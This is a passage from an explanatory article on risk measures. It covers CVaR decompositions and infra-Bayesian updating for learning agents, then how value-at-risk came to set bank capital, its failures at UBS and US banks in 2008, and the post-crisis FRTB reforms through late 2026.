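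The programme makes the choices in the wrong order. A real policy fixes its action first, and the worst case then applies to that action. The programme lets the action depend on the weight the worst case gives to the first state, taking the safe action when the weight is below 60% and the risky one when it is above. No actual policy can do this, because the weight exists only in the calculation. At exactly 60% the two actions tie at 4, so the programme cannot distinguish the best policy from one worth −14. Using a finer grid of shares does not correct the error.

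The decomposition still gives the right value for a fixed policy, which Hau and colleagues suspect is why earlier researchers missed the problem. They also prove that a similar decomposition does work for VaR. VaR is a maximum over the weights instead of a minimum, so the order of choosing weights and actions doesn't matter.

Godbout and Durand (2025) show in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the value the programme assigns to a policy is never below its true value, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The programme was meant to produce one policy for all levels of caution, but they construct a decision problem in which no single policy of this type is best for every starting share. They recommend training a separate policy for each level instead.

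### Recent proposals for learning agents

Nested measures avoid this error, and recent work tries to use them to separate chance from model uncertainty. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply two coherent measures at every step. The inner measure covers random costs under given transition probabilities, and the outer measure covers uncertainty about those probabilities. Their example is a policymaker who cares about the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution. The inner measure takes that average for each candidate distribution, and the outer measure averages the results over the worst half of the distributions.

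The algorithm alternates between updating its beliefs about the transition probabilities and recalculating the policy. Each recalculation treats the current beliefs as fixed for all future steps. The recursion is therefore consistent for given beliefs, but new data can still change the policy in ways that the earlier calculation did not account for.

Rojas and Lee doubt that static or nested risk measures suit an agent that keeps learning indefinitely. A static measure with a fixed end date ignores everything after that date, and one without an end date needs unlimited memory. Their objection to nested measures is that time consistency prevents later observations from changing which of two outcomes the agent considers riskier. But time consistency forbids only a reversal that happens whatever the agent observes. Suppose one position loses 10 on the first branch only and another loses 8 on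 the second branch only. Someone who minimises expected loss prefers the second position today and switches if the second branch occurs, which time consistency allows.

### Updating without forgetting the other branch

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a different fix, infra-Bayesianism, for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their models to describe in full. Each hypothesis is a set of models, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case. They work with utilities, but the same rule applies to losses with the signs reversed.

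Kosoy and Appel fix this by changing how the agent updates. When the first branch occurs, Bayes' rule rescales each model's probabilities on that branch to add up to 1 and discards the second branch. Kosoy and Appel instead keep the first branch's probabilities as they were and attach a constant to each model, equal to what the second branch would have contributed to that model's expected loss under the agent's plan. A final rescaling is the same for all models, so it does not change how the agent ranks actions.

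An agent plans to choose X on the first branch and Y on the second, and the first branch occurs. Under the worst model for X, the loss of 10 has a weight of one half and the second branch adds a constant 1.5, half of Y's loss of 3, for a total of 6.5. Under the worst model for Y, all the weight is on the first branch, and the total is 9. The agent therefore keeps to X. It compared the same totals before it learned which branch occurred, so it has no reason to change its plan.

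In exchange, the agent's choices have to depend on losses in events that did not happen. If the loss on the second branch were 9.5 instead of 3, the totals on the first branch would become 9.75 for X and 9.5 for Y, and the agent would choose Y. Epstein and Schneider rule this out with an axiom that only outcomes that are still possible may affect a preference. The axiom is natural for a person, who would find it odd to base a choice on the loss in a branch that can no longer happen. But it is also part of the reason the scenario set must include the all-red urn. Under Kosoy and Appel's rule, someone who learns that the ball is not green can keep the fact that a third of the balls are red and stick with the bet on "blue or green".

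## How did value-at-risk become the rule for bank capital, and what happened in 2008?

Bank supervisors chose value-at-risk (VaR) before most of this theory existed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, then a group of supervisors from twelve countries, agreed on minimum capital standards for banks in 1988. In 1993 it proposed a standard formula for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the committee agreed, according to its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). By the end of 1997, a bank could use an internal VaR model to set its capital for market risk if its supervisor approved.

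### Three times value-at-risk

The rule starts from the 99% VaR over ten trading days. The bank must recalculate it daily from at least one year of market data, but it may use any type of model. It may also calculate a one-day VaR and multiply it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. This shortcut is correct if daily results are independent and follow the same normal distribution with an average of zero. The capital requirement on day t is then

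$$\text{capital}_t=\max\Big\{\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1},\;\; m\cdot\frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\mathrm{VaR}_{t-i}\Big\},\qquad m\ge 3.$$

A bank whose one-day VaR stays at $10 million has a ten-day VaR of $31.6 million and needs three times that, $94.9 million, in capital. The requirement reacts slowly because it uses a 60-day average. If VaR doubles overnight and stays there, the requirement rises to only $96.5 million the next day and takes 60 trading days, about three months, to double. The previous day's VaR sets the requirement only if it is more than three times the 60-day average.

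Many banks thought a multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Basel Committee replied that extreme price changes are more common than a normal distribution implies, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that no model adequately captures exceptional events. In December 1996 it confirmed the multiplier after tests on the portfolios of major banks, in which internal models generally led to lower capital requirements than the standard formula (Basel Committee, 1996). GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* defends the multiplier as a practical way to provide some cushion against market breaks without modeling events that have not yet happened.

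But a multiple of VaR requires no capital against a position whose VaR is zero, such as a single bond with a default probability below 1%. The amendment, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, sets a multiplier of four on risks specific to single issuers if a bank's model does not adequately capture defaults, but this also adds nothing when VaR is zero. The amendment also requires stress tests, which estimate losses in extreme events such as the stock market crash of 1987. Senior managers and supervisors see the results, but the capital formula does not use them.

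The committee also had to decide how much past data to require. It recognised that a short observation period could give a very low VaR after a long calm spell, and that a long one would react slowly when markets changed. It considered requiring banks to use two periods, but concluded that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits and settled on the one-year minimum.

### Counting exceptions

Supervisors check an internal model by backtesting, or comparing its forecasts with what happened. An exception is a day when the trading loss exceeds the one-day 99% VaR. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), the bank counts its exceptions over the latest 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three, and a higher count can raise the multiplier.

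| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Added to the multiplier | Chance of at least this many, accurate model | Chance of at least this many, model covering only 97% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | green | 0 | – | – |
| 5 | yellow | 0.40 | 10.8% | 87.2% |
| 6 | yellow | 0.50 | 4.1% | 76.3% |
| 7 | yellow | 0.65 | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 8 | yellow | 0.75 | 0.4% | 47.6% |
| 9 | yellow | 0.85 | 0.1% | 33.7% |
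| 10 or more | red | 1.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

No single cut-off works well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about one accurate model in nine. If they rejected only models with ten or more, they would accept 78% of models that produce three times as many exceptions as they should. In the yellow zone, the supervisor therefore normally raises the multiplier, but the bank can argue that the exceptions were bad luck. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic.

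A loss just above VaR and a loss of ten times VaR each count as one exception, although supervisors may take the size into account. The committee did not regard an unexpected burst of volatility as a sign of a bad model, since nearly all models would fail to predict one. Even in the red zone, it allowed a rare exemption when a "major regime shift" changed many volatilities and correlations at once. A financial crisis is a shift of this kind, so the test allowed leniency when a bank was most likely to need more capital.

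### The warning of 2001

In 2001 the committee proposed new standards, Basel II, which would let banks use their own models for more types of risk. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001), written by seven academics, most of them at the London School of Economics, argued that VaR was unsuitable for setting capital and urged the committee to reconsider "before it is too late."

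Some of their objections were familiar criticisms of VaR itself, that it ignores the size of losses beyond the quantile and can penalise diversification. They worried especially about rare losses large enough to threaten a firm, and urged the committee to draw on research into coherent risk measures.

Another objection applies to any risk measure that a bank estimates from recent data, coherent or not. Risk models leave out the effect that banks' responses to forecasts have on markets. Banks with similar models may all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices, so markets behave differently once a crisis starts, and data from just before it become useless for estimating risk.

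Daníelsson and colleagues also criticised the proposal to rely on credit ratings. Rating agencies gave conflicting assessments of the same borrowers and were unregulated, and outsiders could hardly observe the quality of their work. Capital requirements based on ratings would fall in booms and rise in recessions, which would encourage banks to lend too much and then too little.

Basel II had little time to cause the crisis. Petrou notes in *Viewpoint* that it took effect in the European Union only in 2007 and applied to few large American firms before the crash. The 1996 amendment still set the rules for banks' trading positions, so the events of 2007 and 2008 tested it.

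### Five American banks

In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, Federal Reserve economists O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied confidential data from five large US banks. The data included each bank's one-day 99% VaR and actual trading revenue for every trading day from the early 2000s through the crisis. They split the data at June 2007, when the market for new mortgage securities began to collapse.

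Three of the five banks used historical simulation. This method applies each past day's market movements to today's positions to get a list of hypothetical profits and losses, then takes the 99% quantile of the losses as VaR. The five banks used between one and five years of past data, with an average of about three.

An accurate VaR would equal the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days. The table shows each bank's average VaR divided by that loss, calculated from the averages and quantiles in the study.

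| Bank | VaR relative to the accurate level, before June 2007 | VaR relative to the accurate level, in the crisis | Exceptions before June 2007 | Exceptions in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4% of days | 4.0% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.1 | none | 10.0% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.3 | none | 5.1% |
| 5 | – | 0.5 | none | 2.7% |

Before the crisis, the banks' VaRs were about twice as high as they needed to be, partly because trading revenue included fees, which VaR excludes. During the crisis, the VaRs were much too low. Bank 2's losses exceeded its VaR on one day in ten, and its worst loss exceeded VaR by about 38 times the bank's average VaR for the period.

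Over the whole sample, all but one bank had an exception rate statistically consistent with the intended 1%, but almost all the exceptions came during the crisis. A bank with enough capital for scattered exceptions can still fail when they come together, so a correct long-run exception rate is a weak reason to trust a model.

The banks' VaRs rose during the crisis but took months to adjust. At all five banks, less than a quarter of the variation in VaR occurred over periods shorter than three months, compared with about 80% or more of the variation in the size of daily profits and losses. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a model that uses only each bank's past trading revenue and raises its volatility forecast immediately after large gains or losses. Its exception rates in the crisis were between 2.4% and 3.4%, and its exceptions mostly did not cluster. Faster adjustment would therefore have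 corrected much of the error, especially at Bank 2, but not all of it. The model also overreacted to large one-day losses.

They then estimated expected shortfall (ES) from the same revenue data, using a method designed for heavy tails, and compared average ES with the average loss on days when losses exceeded their VaR estimate. On those days, ES was 1% to 16% too low before the crisis and 17% to 45% too low during it. On an average day during the crisis, however, ES was too high, because the volatility forecast jumped after each large loss. The results also depended heavily on the method. For Bank 2, four methods gave average ES values between 3 and 10 during the crisis, in the study's rescaled units, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 before it.

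O'Brien and Szerszen cite a 2002 study, co-written by O'Brien, that found the same pattern at six large US banks from 1998 to 2000. The banks' VaRs were too high in normal times, and their exceptions clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998.

### UBS and the safest mortgage securities

The Swiss bank UBS had a different problem. Its VaR hardly reflected the positions that lost the most. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the country's banking regulator, reports in *Subprime Crisis* (2008) that UBS wrote down its assets by about 42.8 billion US dollars in 2007 and the first half of 2008. About 21.7 billion of this came from "super senior" tranches of collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs.

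A CDO pools debt securities and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The securities in this case were mostly backed by US mortgages to borrowers with weak credit. Losses fall on the junior tranches first and reach the super senior tranche last. Rating agencies gave the super senior tranches their highest rating, AAA. These tranches paid so little interest that outside investors were hard to find, so UBS kept the ones from CDOs it had put together. By mid-2007 it held about 50 billion dollars of them.

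UBS staff regarded the positions as "VaR neutral", so the positions required little regulatory capital and were left out of the key internal risk reports. Senior managers also saw only net figures, which left out hedged positions. Some of the hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. On a holding of 1 billion dollars with 4% protection, a 40% fall would cost 360 million dollars after the hedge, but the reports would show no exposure. UBS bought other protection from specialist bond insurers, but did not allow for these insurers becoming more likely to fail as the securities they insured lost value.

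UBS's stress tests did not reveal the danger either, even though top management relied on them more than on any other risk tool. The tests used historical statistics, and the bank had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. Internal auditors had told a risk committee that an AAA-rated CDO tranche differs from an AAA-rated company bond, because falling markets can quickly wipe out the junior tranches that protect it. The committee asked for a detailed analysis of the bank's positions, but the results came only after the crisis had begun.

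Nothing else limited the size of the position. UBS had discussed limits on the growth of its balance sheet since 2005, but introduced no hard limits until mid-2007. It also lent to all its business units on the same cheap terms, whatever they bought with the money. The super senior tranches earned slightly more than this funding cost, so a unit had to hold a great many to make a worthwhile profit. A cap on the amount held would have constrained the units without any estimate of probabilities, but the Swiss Federal Banking Commission observes that most business lines had no such cap.

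The exceptions came too late to help. Jorion (2009) reports in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* that UBS had no exceptions in 2006 or the first half of 2007, then 16 in the third quarter and 13 in the fourth. Under the 1996 table, the bank was in the green zone until the crisis began and in the red zone by the end of September. The red zone raises the multiplier from three to four, which adds a third to the capital requirement, but at UBS the multiplier applied to a VaR that had left out the largest risk.

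### Competing explanations

Much of the error at the five American banks came from the data window. Jorion shows that the volatility of US shares was unusually low from 2004 to 2006, averaging 0.7% a day. A VaR model that gives equal weight to every day of the past year was therefore slow to reflect the rise in volatility in 2007. A different window would not have solved the main problem at UBS, because highly rated mortgage tranches had shown almost no price changes before 2007.

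A more important error at UBS was that the bank treated the tranches as if their value moved with interest rates on ordinary AAA company bonds, instead of modelling the mortgages. Jorion calls this "an act of blind faith in the credit rating". Similar shortcuts caused losses elsewhere in 2008. Many traders held a company's bond together with a contract that insured it against default, and most risk systems assumed that the two always moved in step. When they did not, traders lost money on positions that their models showed as almost riskless.

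The ratings depended on an assumption about how often borrowers would default together. The agencies simulated losses on the whole pool, then chose the size of the junior tranches so that the senior tranche had a sufficiently low chance of default. Suppose a pool has 100 equal mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the senior tranche loses money only if more than 15 default. If defaults are independent, the senior tranche has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of losing money. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a housing slump in which 32% of borrowers default, and that only 2% default otherwise. The average default rate is still 5%, but the senior tranche now has about a 10% chance of losing money.

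Jorion writes that the agencies calibrated their models to a period of rising house prices and so assumed too little correlation. An error in the correlation barely changes the expected loss of the whole pool, but it can change the risk of the senior tranche by a factor of thousands, as in this example. The tranches that looked safest therefore depended most on the correlation assumption, which the data could hardly test.

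The role of incentives is harder to assess. Jorion cites Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who argued that large banks did not run serious stress tests because they expected governments to rescue them. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS managers knowingly took incalculable risks for bonuses. Staff who built up the positions believed the bank's risk controls worked, and they added to the holdings in the second quarter of 2007. Incentives may still have played a role, because cheap internal funding made buying the tranches rewarding for staff whether or not they saw the danger.

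At UBS, the rating and the use of company bonds as a proxy hid the risk, and funding and the lack of limits made it large. Using VaR contributed because it leaves out rare losses, however large. VaR's lack of subadditivity, the other fault that prompted the coherence axioms, seems to have played little part, since the measured risk of the tranches was close to zero both separately and together.

### Did banks misuse VaR, or was it unfit?

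Jorion, who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, concedes that the crisis exposed serious deficiencies in risk models but thinks banks differed mainly in how they used them. He argues that losses exceeding VaR are supposed to prompt questions. In December 2006, Goldman Sachs noticed that its mortgage desk had had such losses for several days in a row. It investigated, then reduced its exposure to mortgages before the worst losses.

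He also compares the numbers of exceptions at five banks in 2007. Three used a 99% VaR, so each should have had about three exceptions. JPMorgan Chase had 8, Credit Suisse 9 and UBS 29. The other two, both investment banks, used a 95% VaR and should have had about 13 each. Goldman Sachs had 10 and Bear Stearns 27. UBS and Bear Stearns, which had the most exceptions in their groups, also suffered the most devastating losses.

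The comparison shows that VaR failed worse at some banks than at others, but it is weaker evidence that VaR gave useful warnings. At both UBS and Bear Stearns, all but one of the exceptions came after June 2007. Goldman's warning came early because prices on its mortgage desk were already moving. UBS could not have received the same warning from securities whose recorded prices had barely changed.

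The UK's Financial Services Authority was more critical. Under the heading "Misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths", its report on the crisis, *The Turner Review* (2009), discusses whether the faults of risk models are fixable or inherent. In a passage quoted in StrategicRisk's *The UK's Financial Services Authority has published the Turner review*, Turner observes that models had assigned almost no probability to many of the crisis's price movements. He blames this partly on the common assumption that price changes follow a normal distribution, and wants stress tests to supplement VaR. *FSA criticises overreliance on quantitative models* reports that the review also criticised short observation periods and the assumption that past patterns will continue.

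RiskMetrics Group (2009), which sold risk models, replied that some of these were the wrong reasons to abandon VaR, but accepted that there were good ones. The complaint about the normal distribution does not apply to at least some of the banks, since three of the five in the Federal Reserve study used historical simulation, which does not assume a normal distribution. Historical simulation still assumes that the future will resemble the sample, so the complaints about past data fully apply to it.

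Jorion's remedies include giving more weight to recent data, testing assumptions about correlations and using stress tests more. The Federal Reserve study supports the first remedy, since the faster model cut Bank 2's exceptions from 10% of days to 3.4%. But that rate is still more than three times what it should be, which supports the critics. Daníelsson and colleagues had argued in 2001 that no amount of data from before a crisis would describe markets during one. Jorion accepts something close to this for the period after the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, when losses spread through a network of debts that no single firm could see. He calls such risks Knightian uncertainty and doubts that anyone can measure them.

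Jorion also doubts that a higher confidence level would solve the problem. Deutsche Bank reported that, at the end of 2007, it needed 13,611 million euros of capital to cover its losses over a year with 99.98% confidence. Jorion thinks the true figure was uncertain by several billion. Until 2007, the insurer AIG calculated that it had 15 billion dollars more capital than it needed. It then required a government rescue of 170 billion dollars.

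The Basel Committee partly agreed with the critics. Its *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009), which began the reforms, concluded that the rules based on the 1996 amendment did "not capture some key risks". The committee kept VaR for the time being and added to it.

### Would a coherent measure have warned anyone?

Replacing VaR with ES alone would have made little difference at UBS. If a model applies past price changes to a tranche whose price has never fallen, every hypothetical loss is zero, and so is the average of the worst 1%. Every coherent measure whose scenarios only reweight those past days also gives zero.

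ES would have helped if the model had given a large loss a small probability. If the model had allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the super senior tranches would lose 21.7 billion dollars within ten days, their 99% VaR would still have been zero, but their 99% ES would have been 2.17 billion dollars. The ES would have grown with each new purchase, and managers could hardly have called the positions neutral. With a chance of 1 in 100,000, which is closer to the risk people associated with an AAA rating, ES would have been only about 22 million dollars.

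A coherent measure can also be the largest loss across a set of chosen scenarios, as in the SPAN margin system, which doesn't require estimating probabilities from past prices. A scenario in which house prices fell across the United States would have exposed the danger if the bank had also worked out how the fall would affect the tranches. Such a scenario was plausible. Jorion cites a 2008 study by Gunter Löffler, who found that standard statistical models of US house prices would have produced forecast ranges wide enough to include the actual falls. But UBS already ran stress tests on scenarios it chose itself, and it had rejected the severe ones.

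## What did regulators change after 2008, and where do the rules stand now?

The Basel Committee first responded to the crisis in July 2009 by adding a capital requirement based on a second VaR. Banks had to calculate the VaR of their current positions as if a past period of market stress had returned, and hold at least three times this stressed VaR on top of the existing requirement. The bank in the earlier example needed $94.9 million under the 1996 rule. If its stressed VaR was $80 million, it now needed another $240 million, and a calm year would not reduce that addition.

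The package, which became known as Basel 2.5, also introduced a charge for defaults and downgrades of traded bonds. It barred banks from using internal models for most securitisations, the type of asset on which UBS had lost the most. According to the Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), these changes dealt with the most pressing problems but left structural ones. Both VaRs ignored any loss with a probability below 1% and assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any position within ten days without moving its price. Banks could also take full credit for diversification between, say, shares and currencies, using pre-crisis correlations that had not held during the crisis.

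The committee therefore began the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, or FRTB. The trading book contains the positions that a bank holds to trade, while the banking book mostly contains loans. Banks had been able to reduce their capital requirements by moving assets between the two. Under the new rules, a bank whose requirement falls because of such a move has to hold the difference as extra capital. The committee published proposals in 2012 and 2013, a standard in January 2016 and a revised standard in January 2019.

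### Why expected shortfall?

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with ES because ES better captures "tail risk", meaning rare but large losses. The committee later explained that a rule that ignores losses with a probability below 1% encourages banks to hold positions that are safe in normal conditions and disastrous in rare ones. Its case for ES therefore rested more on the size of losses than on subadditivity, the property that had first attracted mathematicians.

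The committee chose a confidence level of 97.5%, at which ES is roughly equal to the 99% VaR it replaced. For a normal distribution, the 97.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean and the 99% VaR is 2.33. The gap is wider for heavy-tailed distributions, but often still modest. With Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model of market returns, ES is about 7% higher than VaR.

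The new measure matters much more for positions with rare, large losses. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 21.7 billion dollars, UBS's super senior tranches had a 99% VaR of zero and a 99% ES of 2.17 billion. Their 97.5% ES was only 868 million, because its scenario set lets an event's probability rise 40-fold instead of 100-fold. The committee chose a level that kept capital for ordinary portfolios about the same, and in doing so gave up some protection against the rarest losses.

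### How the model-based charge works

The rules are in a chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*. A bank starts with its risk factors, the market variables, such as interest rates and share prices, that change the value of its positions. It then calculates a 97.5% ES for a year of severe stress. Many risk factors have no price history that reaches back to the last crisis, so the bank uses a reduced set that does, and scales up the result:

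$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathrm{ES}_{R,S}\times\max\Big\{\frac{\mathrm{ES}_{F,C}}{\mathrm{ES}_{R,C}},\,1\Big\}.$$

Suppose a bank's reduced set of risk factors gives an expected shortfall (ES) of $50 million in the stress period and $10 million in the past year, while the full set gives $12 million in the past year. The bank multiplies the $50 million by 12/10, the ratio of the full ES to the reduced ES in the past year, to get a stressed ES of $60 million. The reduced set must produce at least 75% of the full ES on average, and here it produces 83%.

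A bank has to search a history that includes 2007 for the 12 months that would be worst for its current portfolio. This resembles calculating expected shortfall under several reference models, one for each 12-month window, and taking the largest result. It prevents a calm period from lowering the capital requirement, but every model comes from history, which may not contain a bad year for a new kind of exposure.

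The next step replaces the ten-day assumption with liquidity horizons, the time that a bank would need to sell or hedge under stress without materially moving prices. The horizon is 10 days for the share price of a large company, 40 days for the credit spread of a highly rated corporate bond and 60 days for that of a riskier one. (A credit spread is the extra interest that a bond pays over a safe one.) The longest horizon is 120 days. If the horizons are h₁ = 10, h₂ = 20, h₃ = 40, h₄ = 60 and h₅ = 120, and h₀ = 0, the adjusted figure is

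$$\mathrm{ES}=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\Big(\mathrm{ES}_{10}(j)\sqrt{\frac{h_j-h_{j-1}}{10}}\Big)^2}.$$

ES₁₀(j) is the ten-day ES when only the risk factors with a horizon of at least hⱼ move. A portfolio exposed only to the spreads of riskier corporate bonds, with a ten-day ES of 10 million dollars, has an adjusted ES of 10 × √6, or 24.5 million. The adjustment applies the square-root rule from 1996 to each group of risk factors separately, so it still assumes that losses on successive days are independent.

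The rules also limit how much diversification can reduce the capital charge. The bank calculates ES once for all risk factors together, then separately for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. The charge is the average of the joint figure and the sum of the separate ones. If ES is 60 million dollars for interest rates, 50 million for shares and 80 million for the two together, the charge is 95 million. The sum, 110 million, is what ES would be if the worst outcomes for interest rates and shares always coincided. Averaging gives this pessimistic assumption the same weight as the bank's own estimate of how markets move together.

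A bank's modelled capital requirement is roughly the larger of the latest figure and 1.5 times its 60-day average. The 1.5 multiplier replaced the old one of three, and supervisors can raise it by up to 0.5 after a backtest. The backtest still counts the days when losses exceed the 99% value-at-risk (VaR), because expected shortfall (ES) forecasts are harder to check against outcomes.

VaR is also still used for the separate default charge, which is set at the 99.9% level over one year. The committee wanted default charges in the trading book to match those in the banking book more closely. But VaR handles diversification worst when losses come from defaults. At the 99.9% level, the anomaly of the two bonds occurs again if each has a default probability between about 0.05% and 0.1%. The problem fades in large portfolios, and the rules require default models to reflect concentrations. The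 committee also acknowledges in the rules that standard backtesting can't validate such a model, since an accurate one should have a loss above its VaR only once in a thousand years. Banks therefore have to rely more on stress tests that go beyond past events.

### Charging for doubt about the model

Two parts of the new framework respond directly to the possibility that the model is wrong. One is a rule in the 2019 standard that allows a risk factor into the ES model only if the bank can point to enough real prices for it from the past 12 months. The factor needs either 100 prices or, as the PRA's *CP9/26* (2026) describes the British version, 24 prices with at least four in every 90-day period. The PRA is the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. A factor is "non-modellable" if it fails this test or if its data do not meet certain quality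 standards.

The bank must then calculate the loss from a stress scenario for that factor. The scenario must be at least as severe as the ES standard and span at least 20 days. If the bank can't offer a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must use the largest possible loss, which in terms of scenario sets means that a bank with no usable evidence has to consider every model.

The price count makes capital depend on how much the bank knows, which no law-invariant risk measure can do. But it is a crude indicator because it measures how often an asset trades, and a bank's model of a frequently traded asset can still be badly wrong.

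The 2016 version was also expensive. It mostly added up the charges for separate risk factors, so ten charges of 1 million dollars came to 10 million. The 2019 version assumes partial correlation, which reduces that total to about 6.5 million. The committee still had little idea how much capital the add-on would require. In its impact study, it replaced each bank's reported figure with the median and cut that by 60% to allow for the amendments. On this basis, trading accounted for 4.4% of banks' total risk-weighted assets (the figure to which capital requirements apply) under Basel 2.5, 7.2% under the 2016 standard and 5.3% under the 2019 one.

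The other part is the profit and loss attribution test, which checks for simplifications in the risk model. Each trading desk compares two series of daily profits and losses. One comes from the risk factors and pricing methods in the ES model, and the other from the more detailed pricing models that the desk uses to value its positions. The PRA describes two statistics for comparing them. The Spearman correlation measures whether good and bad days in one series match those in the other, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how far apart the two distributions are. Under the Basel standard, a desk with a moderate mismatch faces a capital surcharge, and one with a large mismatch loses the right to use its model.

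The test can penalise hedging. Suppose a desk's daily results have a standard deviation of 10 million dollars, and the risk model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 million. The correlation between the desk's results and the model's is then close to 1. If the desk hedges until the standard deviation of its results falls to 0.5 million, the correlation drops to about 0.7, which brings the desk closer to failing even though the model's error in dollars hasn't changed.

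A desk can also pass with an inaccurate model, because the test compares two of the bank's own calculations. UBS's risk model valued mortgage tranches as if they were AAA company bonds. If a bank did this in both its risk model and its pricing model, the two calculations would agree. Only backtesting compares the model's forecasts with the desk's results, and even those results depend on how the bank values assets that rarely trade.

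### A fallback and a floor

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) argued that capital rules had come to rely too much on banks' internal models, which reflect "a private view of risk". Supervisors could in theory withdraw permission to use a bad model, but the threat wasn't credible because the old standard formula was so crude that switching to it could greatly increase a bank's capital requirement.

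The committee therefore rewrote the standardised approach. A bank calculates how much its positions gain or lose when each risk factor moves slightly, then scales the result up to the size of a shock set by the committee. It combines the results three times, with high, medium and low correlations, and uses the largest total. Suppose two shocks each cause a loss of 10, and the correlations are 0.625, 0.5 and 0.375. The high correlation gives the largest total, 18.0. If one of the shocks instead causes a gain of 10, the low correlation gives the largest total, 11.2. Like the SPAN margin system, the method takes the largest figure over a short list of scenarios. These scenarios cover wrong correlations, an error that did great damage in 2008.

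The standardised approach also has a default charge and an add-on for risks that the formula misses. For contracts on the weather, for example, the add-on is 1% of face value. The committee allows only this approach for securitisations, because it doubted that banks' models could capture their risks.

Supervisors now grant and withdraw permission for models desk by desk, so a single failure no longer changes the whole bank's capital requirement at once. In 2012 and 2013, the committee also considered using the standardised approach as a floor. The Basel III reforms of December 2017 introduced a floor for all types of risk together, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what they would be under standardised approaches. This limits how much an optimistic model can reduce a bank's capital requirement, regardless of the model's test results.

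### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The Basel Committee's members planned to apply the new market risk rules in 2019, then postponed them to 2022 and again to 2023. Canada and Japan have applied them, but the EU, the UK and the US have not, so banks there that use internal models still calculate capital from VaR and stressed VaR.

| | Standardised approach starts | Internal models start | Profit and loss attribution test |
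|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | monitoring only until the end of 2029 |
| UK | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | monitoring only for three years (proposed) |
| US | no date | no date | three-year transition (proposed) |

American regulators proposed a version in 2023 and met a backlash, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). They issued a new proposal on 19 March 2026 and took comments until 18 June. It would apply the market risk rules to the largest banks and to others with at least $5 billion in trading assets and liabilities, up from the current $1 billion (Simpson Thacher, 2026). It includes a three-year transition for the attribution test, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). ISDA, the trade body for derivatives dealers, calculated that the proposal cuts the capital impact of the internal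 models approach (IMA) by 59%, as Bautzer reported in *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds* (2026). The proposal has no start date, and without one, risk teams will struggle to get funding for the work, Bautzer and Wilkes warn in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026).

The EU had already postponed its rules twice, the most its law allowed, so it softened them instead. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted on 4 June, applies from 1 January 2027 and grants relief until 31 December 2029. The European Parliament and the Council had three months to object, extendable by three more.

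Under the act, a desk that fails the attribution test can keep its model. Two observed prices are enough to make a risk factor modellable, but the fewer prices there are, the longer the liquidity horizon. The bank divides 250 by the number of prices and rounds up to the next standard horizon, so a share price with five observations gets 60 days. If its normal horizon is 10 days, its ES rises to about 2.4 times its usual level. This replaces a sharp cut-off with a charge that grows as price data become scarcer. By contrast, banks' default models must assign a default probability of zero to governments that need no default capital under the standardised approach, so no reweighting of such a model can give their default a positive probability.

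The largest concession is an optional multiplier that scales the new requirement down to the Basel 2.5 level for banks whose requirements would rise. Banks that use it recalculate it every three months, and VaR will in effect still determine their total requirement until the end of 2029.

Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) reports that British banks that already have permission to use models can keep using them during 2027. In June 2026 the PRA proposed further adjustments to the models approach and took comments until 18 September. It would reduce the minimum number of prices from 24 to 16 for risk factors with a horizon of more than 20 days, because the longer horizon already adds capital for illiquidity. A factor with too few prices but otherwise good data would stay in the ES model and carry an extra charge. The PRA would also cap a bank's modelled requirement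 at the standardised one, so doubts about a model could no longer push the requirement above that level.

The Commission is also working on permanent changes. A mid-October workshop considered changes to the attribution test and the default charge, and the European Banking Authority could publish recommendations before the end of the year, according to the trade publication Risk.net (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*). On 3 December, Risk.net reported that the Commission will probably drop a discount on the standardised approach (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*). Dealers would like a new correlation parameter that gives credit for diversification across asset classes.

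### Why banks turned away from models

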